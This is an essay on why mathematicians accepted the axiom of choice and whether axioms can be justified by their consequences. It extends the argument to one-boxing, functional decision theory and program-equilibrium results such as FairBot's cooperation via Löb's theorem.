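We can prove without the axiom that a vector space generated by finitely many vectors has a finite basis, and that all its bases have the same number of elements, called its *dimension*. Without the axiom, both facts can fail for larger spaces. Blass and Kulshreshtha report that if ZF is consistent, it remains consistent with the added claim that some vector space has no basis. It is also consistent with ZF that a vector space has two bases of different sizes, and therefore no well-defined dimension.

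In 1984 Andreas Blass proved that the axiom of choice follows if every vector space has a basis. He started with an arbitrary collection of nonempty sets and built a vector space from their members. A basis of this space determines a finite, nonempty subset of each set, which is enough to derive the full axiom in ZF. An algebraist who wants the theorem for all vector spaces over all fields therefore has to accept the axiom. Schechter notes that it was still unknown whether the axiom follows if only vector spaces over the real numbers are assumed to have bases.

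Algebraists in the 1930s did not have Blass's result. They knew that their proofs used the axiom and that they could not find proofs without it, but nobody had shown that such proofs were impossible.

### How much choice analysis needs

Analysts could often manage with less than the full axiom. Students in a first analysis course learn two definitions of continuity for a function g at a point x. The first requires g(y) to be as close to g(x) as one likes whenever y is close enough to x. The second requires g(a₁), g(a₂), … to approach g(x) whenever the sequence a₁, a₂, … approaches x.

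A function that meets the first definition always meets the second. To prove the converse, suppose that g does not meet the first definition. Then for some distance ε > 0, there are points y as close to x as we like with g(y) at least ε away from g(x). For each n, choose such a point yₙ within 1/n of x. The sequence y₁, y₂, … approaches x, but g(y₁), g(y₂), … does not approach g(x), so g does not meet the second definition.

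This proof requires infinitely many arbitrary choices, and ZF alone does not prove the result. But the choices form a sequence, each made from a set of real numbers, so the proof needs only *countable choice*, which guarantees a choice function for any sequence of nonempty sets. The statement that the two definitions agree is equivalent to countable choice for sets of real numbers. That principle is also enough to prove that Lebesgue's measure is countably additive, meaning that the measures of a sequence of non-overlapping sets add up to the measure of their union. ZF alone does not prove this either.

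Other arguments in analysis require choices that depend on earlier ones. *Dependent choice* allows these and is also weaker than the full axiom. Schechter argues that one of these weaker principles would generally be enough for applied mathematics, because people can make only finitely many measurements and the limits they take are usually limits of sequences. He adds that the proofs become more complicated, so only a few mathematicians with strong philosophical objections to the axiom work this way. Some results in pure analysis need more than dependent choice.

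Analysts who criticized the axiom could thus compromise by accepting weaker forms of it. Borel had objected only to uncountably many choices, and a referee whom Maddy cites says that the Paris analysts eventually settled which forms of choice they would accept and were the first to formulate dependent choice. Algebraists who wanted theorems about every field or every vector space had no such compromise. The theorem that every vector space has a basis is equivalent to the full axiom, and so is the theorem that every nonzero commutative ring with a unit has a maximal ideal, on which much of ring theory relies.

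### Van der Waerden's textbook

B. L. van der Waerden based his *Moderne Algebra* (1930–1931) partly on lectures by Artin and Noether. It quickly became the standard textbook, and Mac Lane (1997) recalls that it remained so. The first volume presented Steinitz's theory of fields and included a six-page chapter on well-orderings and the axiom of choice.

Maddy, following Gregory Moore's history *Zermelo's Axiom of Choice* (1982), writes that Dutch colleagues persuaded van der Waerden to abandon the axiom in his second edition of 1937. Other algebraists protested so strongly that he restored it in the third edition of 1950. Moore concludes that they had come to see the axiom as "indispensable to their discipline".

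*Van der Waerden's Monograph Moderne Algebra* (Bečvář and Bečvářová, 2020) quotes van der Waerden's prefaces, which confirm both changes. In 1937 he wrote that he had tried to avoid questionable set-theoretic reasoning in algebra as far as possible, and had left out the parts of field theory that depended on the axiom. He also wanted the first volume to suit beginners, which may have been a further reason for omitting difficult material. In 1950 he explained that he had restored the sections on well-ordering because many people had asked for them, and that he could now present Steinitz's theory in full generality again.

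The 1950 preface is milder than Moore's account of a protest, but it supports the main point. Van der Waerden gave his readers' wishes as his reason, and in that passage he did not appeal to any new argument that the axiom was true or safe. The thirteen-year gap between the two editions is not good evidence that algebraists went without the axiom in that time, because the war came in between and the second edition of the first volume had sold out in Germany by 1944.

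### What Gödel and Cohen proved

Gödel announced in 1938 that adding the axiom of choice to ZF cannot introduce a contradiction. He proved this by constructing a restricted universe of sets in stages, starting with an empty stage. Each new stage consists of the subsets of the previous stage that can be defined by a formula, which may refer to particular sets in that stage. After infinitely many stages, one collects everything so far and continues, through all the ordinals. Gödel showed that the result, called the *constructible universe*, satisfies every axiom of ZF. It also satisfies the axiom of choice, because each set in it has an address made up of the stage where it first appears, a formula that defines it, and the earlier sets to which the formula refers. These addresses can be well-ordered, so "take the member with the first address" is a rule for choosing from any nonempty set. If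 ZF with the axiom of choice led to a contradiction, one could repeat the derivation with every statement restricted to constructible sets and derive a contradiction from ZF alone.

Gödel obtained the axiom by admitting only definable sets. His notion of definability is much looser than Lebesgue's, because his definitions can refer to sets from earlier stages, and there are far more stages than anyone could name.

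Fraenkel took the first step towards the opposite result in 1922. He worked with a set theory that includes *atoms*, objects that have no members but are not the empty set. Suppose there are infinitely many pairs of atoms, like Russell's socks. Fraenkel kept only the sets that depend on only finitely many atoms, and whose members, members' members and so on do too. A set depends only on certain atoms if it stays the same whenever one swaps the members of any pairs that contain none of those atoms. The collection of all the pairs passes this test, but a choice function for the collection would fail it. If the function passed, some pair would contain none of the atoms it depends on, so swapping the two members of that pair would leave the function unchanged. But the function picks one of the two, and the swap would make it pick the other.

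ZF has no atoms, and its sets are not interchangeable in this way, so Fraenkel's argument did not apply to it directly. In 1963 Cohen overcame this problem with a method called *forcing*. He began with a model of ZF, a structure in which the axioms hold, and added a sequence of pairs of new sets of real numbers so that every fact about them follows from some finite amount of information. No finite amount of information is enough to tell which member of a pair is which, so Cohen could use a version of Fraenkel's swapping argument to show that the sequence has no choice function in the new model. The axiom of choice fails in this model, which also satisfies ZF, so ZF cannot prove it.

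### Why mathematicians accepted the axiom

The early dates best fit the view that mathematicians accepted the axiom because it was useful. Hamel used the well-ordering theorem in 1905, Steinitz in 1910, and Artin and Schreier in 1927. Van der Waerden's first edition and Zorn's lemma had both appeared by 1935. Hilbert had also come to regard the axiom as essential to mathematics, and in the 1920s he used a form of it to defend classical methods against the intuitionists, who rejected existence proofs that gave no way to construct the object. Moore's chapter on the decades before Gödel's result covers work in algebra, topology, logic and analysis, and a review published by the Mathematical Association of America lists about thirty mathematicians who appear in it.

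None of these mathematicians had a proof that the axiom was safe. Much of its adoption therefore happened before Gödel's result and cannot be due to it. Banach and Tarski's 1924 theorem, which uses the axiom to turn one ball into two of the same size, did not stop the axiom from spreading.

But the axiom's usefulness had not ended the controversy by 1937. Van der Waerden knew what the axiom could do for algebra, and he still thought the reasoning was questionable enough to leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that doubts about the axiom's soundness remained until Gödel dispelled them. In *Zermelo's Axiom of Choice*, Moore calls the years from 1940 to 1963 "A Period of Stability". These dates suggest that Gödel's proof helped turn a widely used but disputed principle into a standard one.

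Gödel's 1938 proof would have mattered most to people like Hardy, who had been inclined to assume the axiom unless it led to contradictions. He could now be sure that it would not, provided that ZF was consistent. The proof gave Baire much less reason to change his mind, since he had already agreed in 1905 that Zermelo's assumption was not contradictory. Lebesgue's objection was also about what it means for something to exist, which a consistency proof does not settle. Cohen's result came too late to explain why mathematicians accepted the axiom.

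Opposition to the axiom declined partly through generational change. Peano and Baire died in 1932 and Lebesgue in 1941, and there is little sign that any of them gave up his objections. Meanwhile, younger algebraists learned the axiom as a standard tool from Steinitz's paper and from textbooks. But age does not explain who took which side at the start. Hadamard, who defended Zermelo in 1905, was the oldest of the four French correspondents, and Fréchet, who called the axiom a well-known truth in Tarski's story, was only three years younger than Lebesgue.

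Familiarity is harder to separate from usefulness. The readers who asked van der Waerden to restore the missing sections knew the results they were losing, but were also used to having them. Once a large body of algebra depended on the axiom, giving it up would have meant rewriting that work, whatever the original reasons for adopting it. Familiarity could then help keep the axiom in place, but it does not explain the axiom's early use. Steinitz and Artin used it while it was still unfamiliar and disputed because they could not otherwise prove the theorems they wanted.

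In a 1964 logic textbook quoted in Arbital's *Axiom of Choice*, Elliott Mendelson wrote that the axiom had become less controversial because most mathematicians found it quite plausible and because it had so many applications that rejecting it would be "a wilful hobbling of the practicing mathematician". Schechter, who like Mendelson cites no survey, claims that most mathematicians outside logic and set theory accept the axiom chiefly because it makes their work simpler.

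The plausibility that Mendelson mentions may have grown during these decades. Maddy explains that modern set theorists share Hadamard's view that a set can exist even if nobody can define it, and one of them, Donald Martin, calls the axiom "one of the least problematic" in set theory. By the time this view was common, mathematicians had been working successfully with undefined choice functions for decades, and this experience may have made it seem more natural. If so, the axiom's usefulness also contributed to its acceptance indirectly, by changing what mathematicians found obvious.

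## The view that an axiom can be justified by its consequences

Mathematicians accepted the axiom of choice partly because it was useful, but whether that was a good reason is a separate question. Russell, Gödel and Maddy all thought that an axiom's consequences can be good reasons to believe it, and all three explained how by comparing mathematics with natural science.

### Russell's regressive method

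On the traditional picture of mathematics, which goes back to Euclid, the axioms are certain and proofs pass this certainty on to the theorems. Russell at first hoped to derive all of mathematics from indubitable laws of logic. *Intuition and Observation* (Ash and Clarke-Doane 2023) gives two reasons why he gave up. The paradox he sent to Frege showed that even a seemingly trivial principle about collections could be false. His project also needed axioms that almost nobody claimed were self-evident, including the axiom of choice and the axiom of infinity, which states that there is an infinite set.

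In 1907 Russell proposed that consequences often support the axioms from which they are derived. We are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than we are of any axiom from which a logician might derive it, so the derivation gives us a reason to believe the axiom. He wrote that "the inferring of premises from consequences is the essence of induction", and concluded that mathematicians arrive at their basic principles in much the same way as scientists do at general laws. Heron, in *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues*, notes that Russell used this *regressive method* to defend the axiom of reducibility, a much-criticised assumption of his system.

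Someone who follows the method starts with statements that seem plainly true, looks for general principles that imply them, and then examines what else those principles imply. Implying plain truths is not enough to justify a principle, since a contradictory theory implies every statement, true or false. If a principle implies something that seems false, one must give up either the principle or the conflicting judgement. Ash and Clarke-Doane identify this process with *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's method in ethics of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

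The axiom of choice has both plausible and implausible consequences. It implies that, of any two sets, one is at least as large as the other, and that combining a sequence of countable sets never produces an uncountable one, which are both plausible. But it also implies that the real numbers have a well-ordering and that a ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size, which many people find hard to believe. One could reject the axiom, keep only a weaker form such as countable choice, or decide that ordinary intuitions about space are unreliable here. Russell's method does not settle in advance which response is best.

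### Gödel's criterion of success

Gödel wrote in 1944 that later developments had largely justified Russell's view. He made the view more specific in a 1947 essay on Cantor's conjecture about the size of the set of real numbers. He suspected that ZFC could not settle the conjecture, so he asked what could justify adding new axioms. He thought some would follow from the concept of set. He also held that mathematicians could accept an axiom with no such "intrinsic necessity" because of its success.

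Gödel called an axiom successful if it was fruitful in consequences, above all in "verifiable" consequences, which mathematicians can also prove without the axiom. In a passage quoted in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* (Barton, Ternullo and Venturi 2020), he says that a successful axiom makes proofs of these consequences considerably simpler and easier to discover, and condenses many different proofs into one. He also suggested, in a passage quoted in *Which Axioms of Set Theory Are Intrinsically Justified?* (McCallum 2017), that some axioms might have so many verifiable consequences, and provide such powerful methods, that mathematicians would have to accept them at least in the sense that they accept a well-established physical theory.

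Verifiable consequences resemble the predictions of a scientific theory because one can check them without assuming the theory. Barton and colleagues give an example from Donald Martin's work on determinacy axioms, which state that in certain infinite games one of the two players always has a winning strategy. Martin used these axioms to derive a result about *Turing degrees*, which classify sets of natural numbers by what a computer could calculate with access to them. The result is that for any collection of degrees of the relevant kind, either the collection or its complement contains a *cone*, meaning all the degrees at or above some given degree.

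Martin found this so implausible that he expected to refute determinacy with it. He looked for a counterexample among the collections he knew, but in each case he could prove from ZFC alone that the collection or its complement contained a cone. He regarded this as prediction and confirmation, fully analogous to striking cases in the empirical sciences.

### Hindman's theorem

Gödel was thinking of axioms that go beyond ZFC, but his criterion also applies to the axiom of choice. A good test case is Neil Hindman's theorem about colouring the positive whole numbers. It states that if each number has one of finitely many colours, then there is an infinite set X of numbers such that every member of X, and every sum of finitely many different members of X, has the same colour.

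For example, suppose the odd numbers are red and the even numbers are blue. The set of all even numbers works, because all of its sums are even and therefore blue. No infinite set of odd numbers works, because the sum of two odd numbers is blue. The theorem guarantees that some set works however irregular the colouring is.

Hindman's original proof, published in 1974, uses fairly elementary methods and does not need the axiom of choice. Blass and Kulshreshtha report that it is so hard to follow that Hindman suggested using it to torture graduate students. He described a later proof, by Fred Galvin and Steven Glazer, as "the shortest and, to my mind, prettiest".

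The Galvin–Glazer proof uses *ultrafilters*. Each ultrafilter classifies every set of numbers as large or small. Exactly one of a set and its complement is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large.

1. Use the axiom of choice to obtain an ultrafilter that counts every finite set as small.
2. There is a way of adding such ultrafilters to one another. Use Zorn's lemma to find one that gives itself when added to itself. This ultrafilter has a useful property. For a set A and a number n, let A − n be the set of all numbers m such that n + m is in A. If A is large, then A − n is also large for a large set of numbers n.
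3. Since there are only finitely many colours, the numbers of one colour form a large set. Call this set A.
4. Pick a number x₁ in A such that A − x₁ is large. The overlap of A and A − x₁ is then large too. Call it A₁. For every m in A₁, both m and x₁ + m are in A. Next, pick a larger number x₂ in A₁ such that A₁ − x₂ is large. Now x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are all in A. Continuing in this way gives an infinite set whose sums are all in A, so they all have the same colour.

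Only steps 1 and 2 require the axiom. Step 4 also involves infinitely many choices, but the rule "take the smallest suitable number" determines each one.

Hindman's theorem fits Gödel's criterion well. Mathematicians can prove it without the axiom of choice, but the axiom gives them a much shorter proof that they can remember. It is less clear whether this is evidence that the axiom is true. A theorem that ZF proves on its own holds whether or not the axiom does, so it cannot favour the axiom over its negation. If ZF had instead refuted a consequence of the axiom, the two would have been inconsistent. Passing such checks was therefore informative for Martin, who had seriously expected a contradiction. In the case of choice, Gödel had already ruled out a contradiction in 1938, provided that ZF is consistent. Hindman's theorem therefore mainly supports the axiom as an efficient tool.

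People can also disagree about which of two proofs is simpler. The Cantor–Schröder–Bernstein theorem states that if each of two sets is at most as large as the other, then they are the same size. The usual ZF proof constructs a pairing of their elements, which is tedious. With the axiom of choice, one can compare well-orderings of the two sets instead. Blass and Kulshreshtha call this conceptually simpler, but only for readers who take the standard facts about well-orderings for granted. The Galvin–Glazer proof has a similar drawback, since it relies on much more set theory than Hindman's original proof.

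### Maddy's account

Set theory textbooks often derive the axioms of ZFC from a concept of set and discuss consequences only when they reach further axioms. In *Believing the Axioms*, Maddy argues that this wrongly gives the standard axioms a special status. Mathematicians have defended even the most obvious axioms partly by their consequences. The axiom of extensionality states that sets with the same members are the same set, which is almost a definition, yet some of its defenders point out that it makes set theory simpler and more convenient. Three set theorists whom Maddy quotes defend the axiom of infinity on the grounds that analysis is impossible without infinite sets. The philosopher George Boolos accepted another standard axiom, replacement, because it had "many desirable consequences and (apparently) no undesirable ones".

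If Maddy is right, the axiom of choice is not unusual in being defended by its consequences. But her 1988 paper mostly records the reasons mathematicians give for accepting axioms, and she presents it as a preliminary to asking when such reasons are good.

In her 2011 book *Defending the Axioms*, Maddy goes further. She argues that obviousness and the concept of set matter only insofar as they lead to good mathematics, and that the fundamental support for an axiom is all extrinsic. She uses "depth" for a range of qualities that make mathematics good, including fruitfulness and effectiveness, and holds that judgements of depth are objective. She argues that it is not up to us that the axiom of choice takes so many forms and plays a fundamental role in so many areas. On her view, being fond of a theorem does not make it deep, and the whole mathematical community could follow a fashion and miss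 the deep mathematics without anyone realising.

Maddy supports this by pointing out that mathematicians are not free to follow their whims. Platonists explain this constraint by appealing to a world of abstract objects that mathematicians try to describe. Maddy thinks facts about depth explain it better, because they are closer to the constraints mathematicians actually experience. Heron finds the argument unclear. If its premise is that objective facts constrain mathematicians, the argument is circular. If its premise is only that mathematicians feel constrained, Maddy still has to show that objective facts about depth best explain the feeling.

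### Whether the weighing is subjective

Heron agrees that fruitfulness can justify an axiom, and calls the axiom of choice a paradigm case. He objects to how Maddy combines fruitfulness with other virtues, such as simplicity and unifying power. He bases his objection on Thomas Kuhn's argument that scientists choosing between theories share a list of virtues but have no neutral procedure for weighing them.

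Heron accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that it is an objective fact whether axioms have a particular virtue, such as whether ZFC unifies different areas of mathematics. But judging one set of axioms better overall than another usually requires deciding how much each virtue counts. Set theory is about sets, so it does not determine how much simplicity is worth compared with unifying power. Scientists can adjust their weightings when predictions succeed or fail, but Heron thinks that mathematicians have no comparable feedback when they choose axioms. Two people could therefore know all the relevant mathematics, reason perfectly and still accept different axioms because they weigh the virtues differently.

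The full axiom of determinacy implies that every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable and well-behaved in other ways, but it contradicts the axiom of choice. Barton and colleagues point out that both axioms look fruitful, and ask how anyone could choose between them on extrinsic grounds alone. Someone who cares most about the real numbers might prefer determinacy, while an algebraist who wants a basis for every vector space needs choice. Set theorists have avoided part of this conflict by studying restricted forms of determinacy alongside the axiom of choice.

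Barton and colleagues also cite experiments by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, who asked mathematicians to rate the qualities of a proof. Their ratings differed widely, and neither research area nor career stage predicted them. The word "fruitful" correlated with judgements of usefulness and "deep" with judgements of beauty, which suggests that Maddy's single word covers different things. However, these studies were about proofs rather than axioms, and mathematicians' ratings could differ even if there were a correct answer.

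Heron's objection does not imply that any choice of axioms is as good as any other. Some weightings are unreasonable, and no weighing is necessary when one theory is at least as good as its rival in every respect. But in 1905 set theory with the axiom of choice was not better than set theory without it in every respect. Mathematicians could expect to prove more theorems with the axiom, but they had to accept the existence of sets that nobody could define. Hadamard thought the theorems were worth this and Lebesgue did not, and neither had to be mistaken about what the axiom implied. According to Heron, Maddy herself seemed less confident by 2015 that judgements of depth are objective in the stronger sense.

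### Intuitions and observations

Ash and Clarke-Doane object to an earlier step in the comparison with science. Scientists who disagree about a theory usually agree about the observations it has to explain. Some physicists believe that much of the universe consists of dark matter, and others want to revise the laws of gravity instead, but both groups accept the same measurements. In Russell's method, intuitions are supposed to serve as the observations. Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that intuitions cannot do this, because mathematicians who study foundations do not share the same ones.

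Their examples include some very basic principles. Hermann Weyl rejected the principle that every nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Edward Nelson distrusted mathematical induction, the standard way of proving that something holds for all natural numbers. Doron Zeilberger denies that every whole number has a successor.

One might reply that such people are rare, but Ash and Clarke-Doane answer that Nelson was still a fine mathematician, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could make major contributions to an empirical science while rejecting comparably basic observations. They also doubt that a poll of mathematicians would settle much. Most of those who accept the axiom of choice have not examined the case for it, and Martin remarks that mathematicians probably often accept an axiom just because they know it is standard. We have reason to expect people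 to perceive their surroundings accurately, but no similar reason to expect true intuitions about infinite sets to be popular. Ash and Clarke-Doane conclude that rival set theories may each be true of different objects, which is a form of pluralism.

Their objection weakens Russell's version of the view more than Gödel's. Hardly anyone in the dispute over choice doubted ordinary arithmetic, and a critic of the axiom can accept Hindman's theorem because of its original proof, so both sides can accept Gödel's verifiable consequences. But these consequences hold with or without the axiom. A critic can decline to accept those that depend on it, such as a basis for every vector space, as Lebesgue did with Cantor's theorem about countable subsets. People who already want the axiom's consequences therefore have a strong reason to adopt it, and everyone else has a much weaker one.

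### What "fruitful" can mean

An argument from fruitfulness also depends on how the axiom is fruitful. An axiom can be fruitful in at least four ways, and it can be fruitful in some of them but not others.

- An axiom can yield new theorems that mathematicians could not prove without it. The axiom of choice gives every field an algebraic closure, for example. This is useful to anyone who wants the theorem, but someone who doubts the axiom can doubt the theorem too.
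- An axiom can give simpler proofs of theorems that mathematicians can already prove. Hindman's theorem is one example. Another is that if three copies of a set A are together no larger than three copies of a set B, then A is no larger than B. This is hard to prove in ZF when the sets are infinite, but easy with the axiom of choice, which makes three copies of an infinite set the same size as the set itself.
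- An axiom can unify a subject by replacing many separate arguments with one. With the axiom of choice, multiplying two infinite sizes always gives the larger of the two, and this single rule settles many questions about infinite sets, including the one about three copies.
- An axiom can serve other fields. Algebraists, analysts and topologists all use the axiom of choice for purposes of their own. Maddy contrasts it with replacement, whose known benefits were long confined to set theory, until work by Harvey Friedman and Martin in the 1970s showed that a theorem about fairly simple sets of real numbers depends on it.

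## The case that one-boxing and updateless principles could win by their results

Algebraists adopted the axiom of choice because it gave them theorems they wanted. Defenders of one-boxing and updateless principles also start from results, but mostly from what agents gain, such as money or a rescue from the desert. In the blog essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky proposes first looking at which agents leave with the most money, then working out a theory of such agents, and only then deciding which choices are reasonable. Russell's regressive method also reasons from consequences back to principles.

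### Greene's experimental method

Greene turns this idea into an explicit method. He compares decision theorists to scientists testing a drug. The scientists vary the treatment and measure its effect on a disease, while decision theorists vary something about an agent and measure how well the agent does. Because the theorists' experiments are thought experiments, the theorists work out the average result from the description of the problem.

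Greene's inspiration is Thomas Schelling's work on coordination games. In one game, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so the players should pick at random, and they would match half the time. In practice, most people say heads, so they match more often. Schelling held that the best rule players can find is a rational one, whatever the reasoning behind it.

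In Newcomb's problem, the result of the experiment depends on what is varied. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing always yields $1,000 more. If we vary the agents' decision theory and let the predictor respond to each kind of agent, one-boxers tend to get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,000. The second experiment also measures a causal effect, because an agent's decision theory can influence the prediction. Greene concludes that one can favour one-boxing and still share the general aims of causal decision theory. But a causal decision theorist who thinks acts are the right thing to test can accept the experimental method and still two-box.

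As controls, Greene requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited reasoning power, and that their rewards not depend on which theory they hold as such. If a demon killed causal decision theorists, that would not be evidence against their theory, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug would not show that the drug is ineffective. The method also gives the usual answer in the smoking lesion case. Neither smoking nor the agent's decision theory affects the lesion, so the more successful agents smoke.

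Greene's method does not go as far as functional decision theory. His experiment starts when the agent could first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent's theory cannot have influenced it, and Greene thinks such a case tests whatever produced the agent. Functional decision theorists think the timing doesn't matter, as long as the predictor modelled the agent's decision procedure accurately.

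Greene finds a related problem in Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, which is close to an updateless principle. Meacham's agents follow the policy that looks best by their initial probabilities, before they have any evidence. If they evaluate policies causally, they need to know whether the prediction has already been made. Committing to one-box costs $1,000 and can gain $1,000,000 only if the prediction is still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, the commitment is worthwhile only if the probability that the prediction is still to come is above about 0.001, and it is hard to see how an agent without evidence could estimate that probability. Greene finds none of the existing success-first theories entirely satisfactory, but he suggests that functional decision theory might avoid the problem.

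### One rule for several problems

The best case for unification comes from functional decision theory. When a causal decision theorist considers an act, she imagines changing the act and its effects while everything else stays the same. A functional decision theorist instead imagines changing the output of her decision procedure and everything that depends on that output, including accurate predictions of it.

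Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it would be strange to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other's answer stayed the same. The same rule applies to three of the earlier cases.

- **Newcomb's problem.** The prediction depends on the agent's procedure, so the agent one-boxes.
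- **The smoking lesion.** The lesion does not depend on the procedure, so refraining would not make cancer less likely, and the agent smokes.
- **Parfit's hitchhiker.** The agent considers what its procedure outputs when it is safe in the city. If the output were "refuse", the driver would probably have noticed and left the agent in the desert, so the agent pays.

Gibbard and Harper argued that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke, or one-box and refrain from smoking. Functional decision theorists reject this dilemma because they think the prediction depends on the agent's decision in a way that the lesion does not.

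Death in Damascus, another problem that Gibbard and Harper made popular, tests the rule differently. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he has perfectly predicted where she will be. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost equivalent to $1,000. Surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to her. A functional decision theorist sees that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

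A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed, so the more she expects to stay in Damascus, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. James Joyce proposes that she deliberate until both options look equally good. Let *p* be her probability of staying, which is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus.

- Staying: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000
- Fleeing: *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

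These are equal when *p* is 0.5005. If she picks a city with these odds by a method Death can predict, she pays $1,000 for nothing almost half the time. She also evaluates her options as if she had about an even chance of survival, when she has none. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would therefore refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin, even though Death could not predict it and it would give her a real 50% chance.

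Greene describes a possible reply. If both cities look equally good, the traveller must break the tie somehow, so her real options are a predictable method of breaking it and the coin. A causal decision theorist who sees her options this way buys the coin. This reply needs an extra step that functional decision theorists don't need.

An axiom can also be fruitful by giving simpler proofs of known results, and decision theory has a rough counterpart. A causal decision theorist would commit in advance to one-boxing, which takes foresight and may cost money. When both boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the money leads her to take both boxes. A functional decision theorist needs neither the commitment nor the blindfold. Her rivals agree that the outcome is worth having but disagree about how to get it, much as critics of the axiom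 of choice could accept Hindman's theorem but not the proof that uses ultrafilters.

This is unification, but weaker than what the axiom of choice provides for infinite sizes, where each answer is a theorem. Functional decision theory gives verdicts about what to do, and only some resemble Gödel's verifiable consequences. Causal decision theorists already accept that the agent in the smoking lesion problem should smoke, but most people do not accept that an agent who can see $1,000,000 in one box should leave the other box behind. Functional decision theory also needs a description of what depends on the agent's procedure, and nobody has a general method for producing one.

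### Cooperation between programs

The theorems closest to this debate are about computer programs that read each other's code. This work starts from the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

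In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two players who each choose an act both defect and get 1 each. In another version of the game, each player submits a program, which sees the other's code before it cooperates or defects. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, but J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had already described a suitable program, now known as CliqueBot.

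CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Both players submitting CliqueBot is therefore a program equilibrium, but a fragile one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program's code would end the cooperation.

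*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a less fragile program called FairBot. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, proves that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each copy cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, which might seem to lead to an endless regress and mutual defection.

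The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that Peano arithmetic then proves P itself.

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is a proof of P, then FairBot's condition for cooperating is met, so P is true. This follows from FairBot's code, and Peano arithmetic can prove it.
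3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
4. Both copies therefore cooperate, and each player gets 3.

To see that this is a program equilibrium, suppose that one player replaces FairBot with another program, X, and assume that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates, there is a proof that X cooperates, so X does cooperate and gets 3. If FairBot defects, X gets 1 or 0, so no replacement gets more than 3. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages.

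FairBot gets only 3 against a program that always cooperates, when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore introduce PrudentBot, which adds a second condition for cooperating, a proof from slightly stronger axioms that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot gets 5 against a program that always cooperates, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

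Other researchers have continued this work. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extended the cooperation result to programs with limited resources. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) contains another derivation of FairBot's equilibrium. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked their results with the proof-checking software Lean 4 and studied programs with only partial information about each other. If the programs learn nothing about each other, the game is the same as the ordinary one. In the experiments, better information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium.

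None of these theorems depends on a disputed principle of rational choice. The FairBot proof uses only arithmetic and logic, and a program equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium in the game of choosing programs. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and could even submit FairBot herself, because the other program reads her code and so her choice causally affects what it does. The theorems also do not show that rational players will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which players choose definite acts survives in the program game, so mutual defection remains possible.

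The dispute arises only if one asks whether FairBot's own act is rational. Once there is a proof that the other program will cooperate, defecting seems to offer 5 instead of 3. But if FairBot defected then, there would have been no such proof. The hitchhiker is in much the same position after reaching the city. The theorem establishes what each program gets, but not whether an agent in FairBot's position should cooperate.

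Rival decision theories helped inspire the 2014 paper. Barasz and colleagues mention philosophical alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory, and compare exchanging code to Newcomb's problem. Borel had similarly valued arguments about undefined objects as a guide to new results. But the subject did not depend on this inspiration, since Howard and McAfee had found CliqueBot decades earlier. In the 1980s, Ken Binmore considered players with access to each other's code, but he still thought that cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational.

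A theorem that functional decision theorists do at least as well as their rivals in every fair problem would be more relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which their theory loses, but they haven't proved a theorem because they have no precise definition of fairness. The work on programs suggests that such a theorem would need careful restrictions. Barasz and colleagues show that if two programs of FairBot's general type behave differently, there is always a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so no program of this type can be best against every opponent.

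### Designing artificial agents

The field most likely to use updateless principles is the design of artificial agents. Yudkowsky and Soares list a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, among the forerunners of their own theory. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky explains why such principles interested him as a researcher on AI systems that can modify themselves. A two-boxing system that expects to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite its own code to one-box, which is an easy way for it to commit itself. If it expects such problems without knowing their exact form, it needs a general disposition that does well in all of them, and Yudkowsky wanted a formal theory of that disposition.

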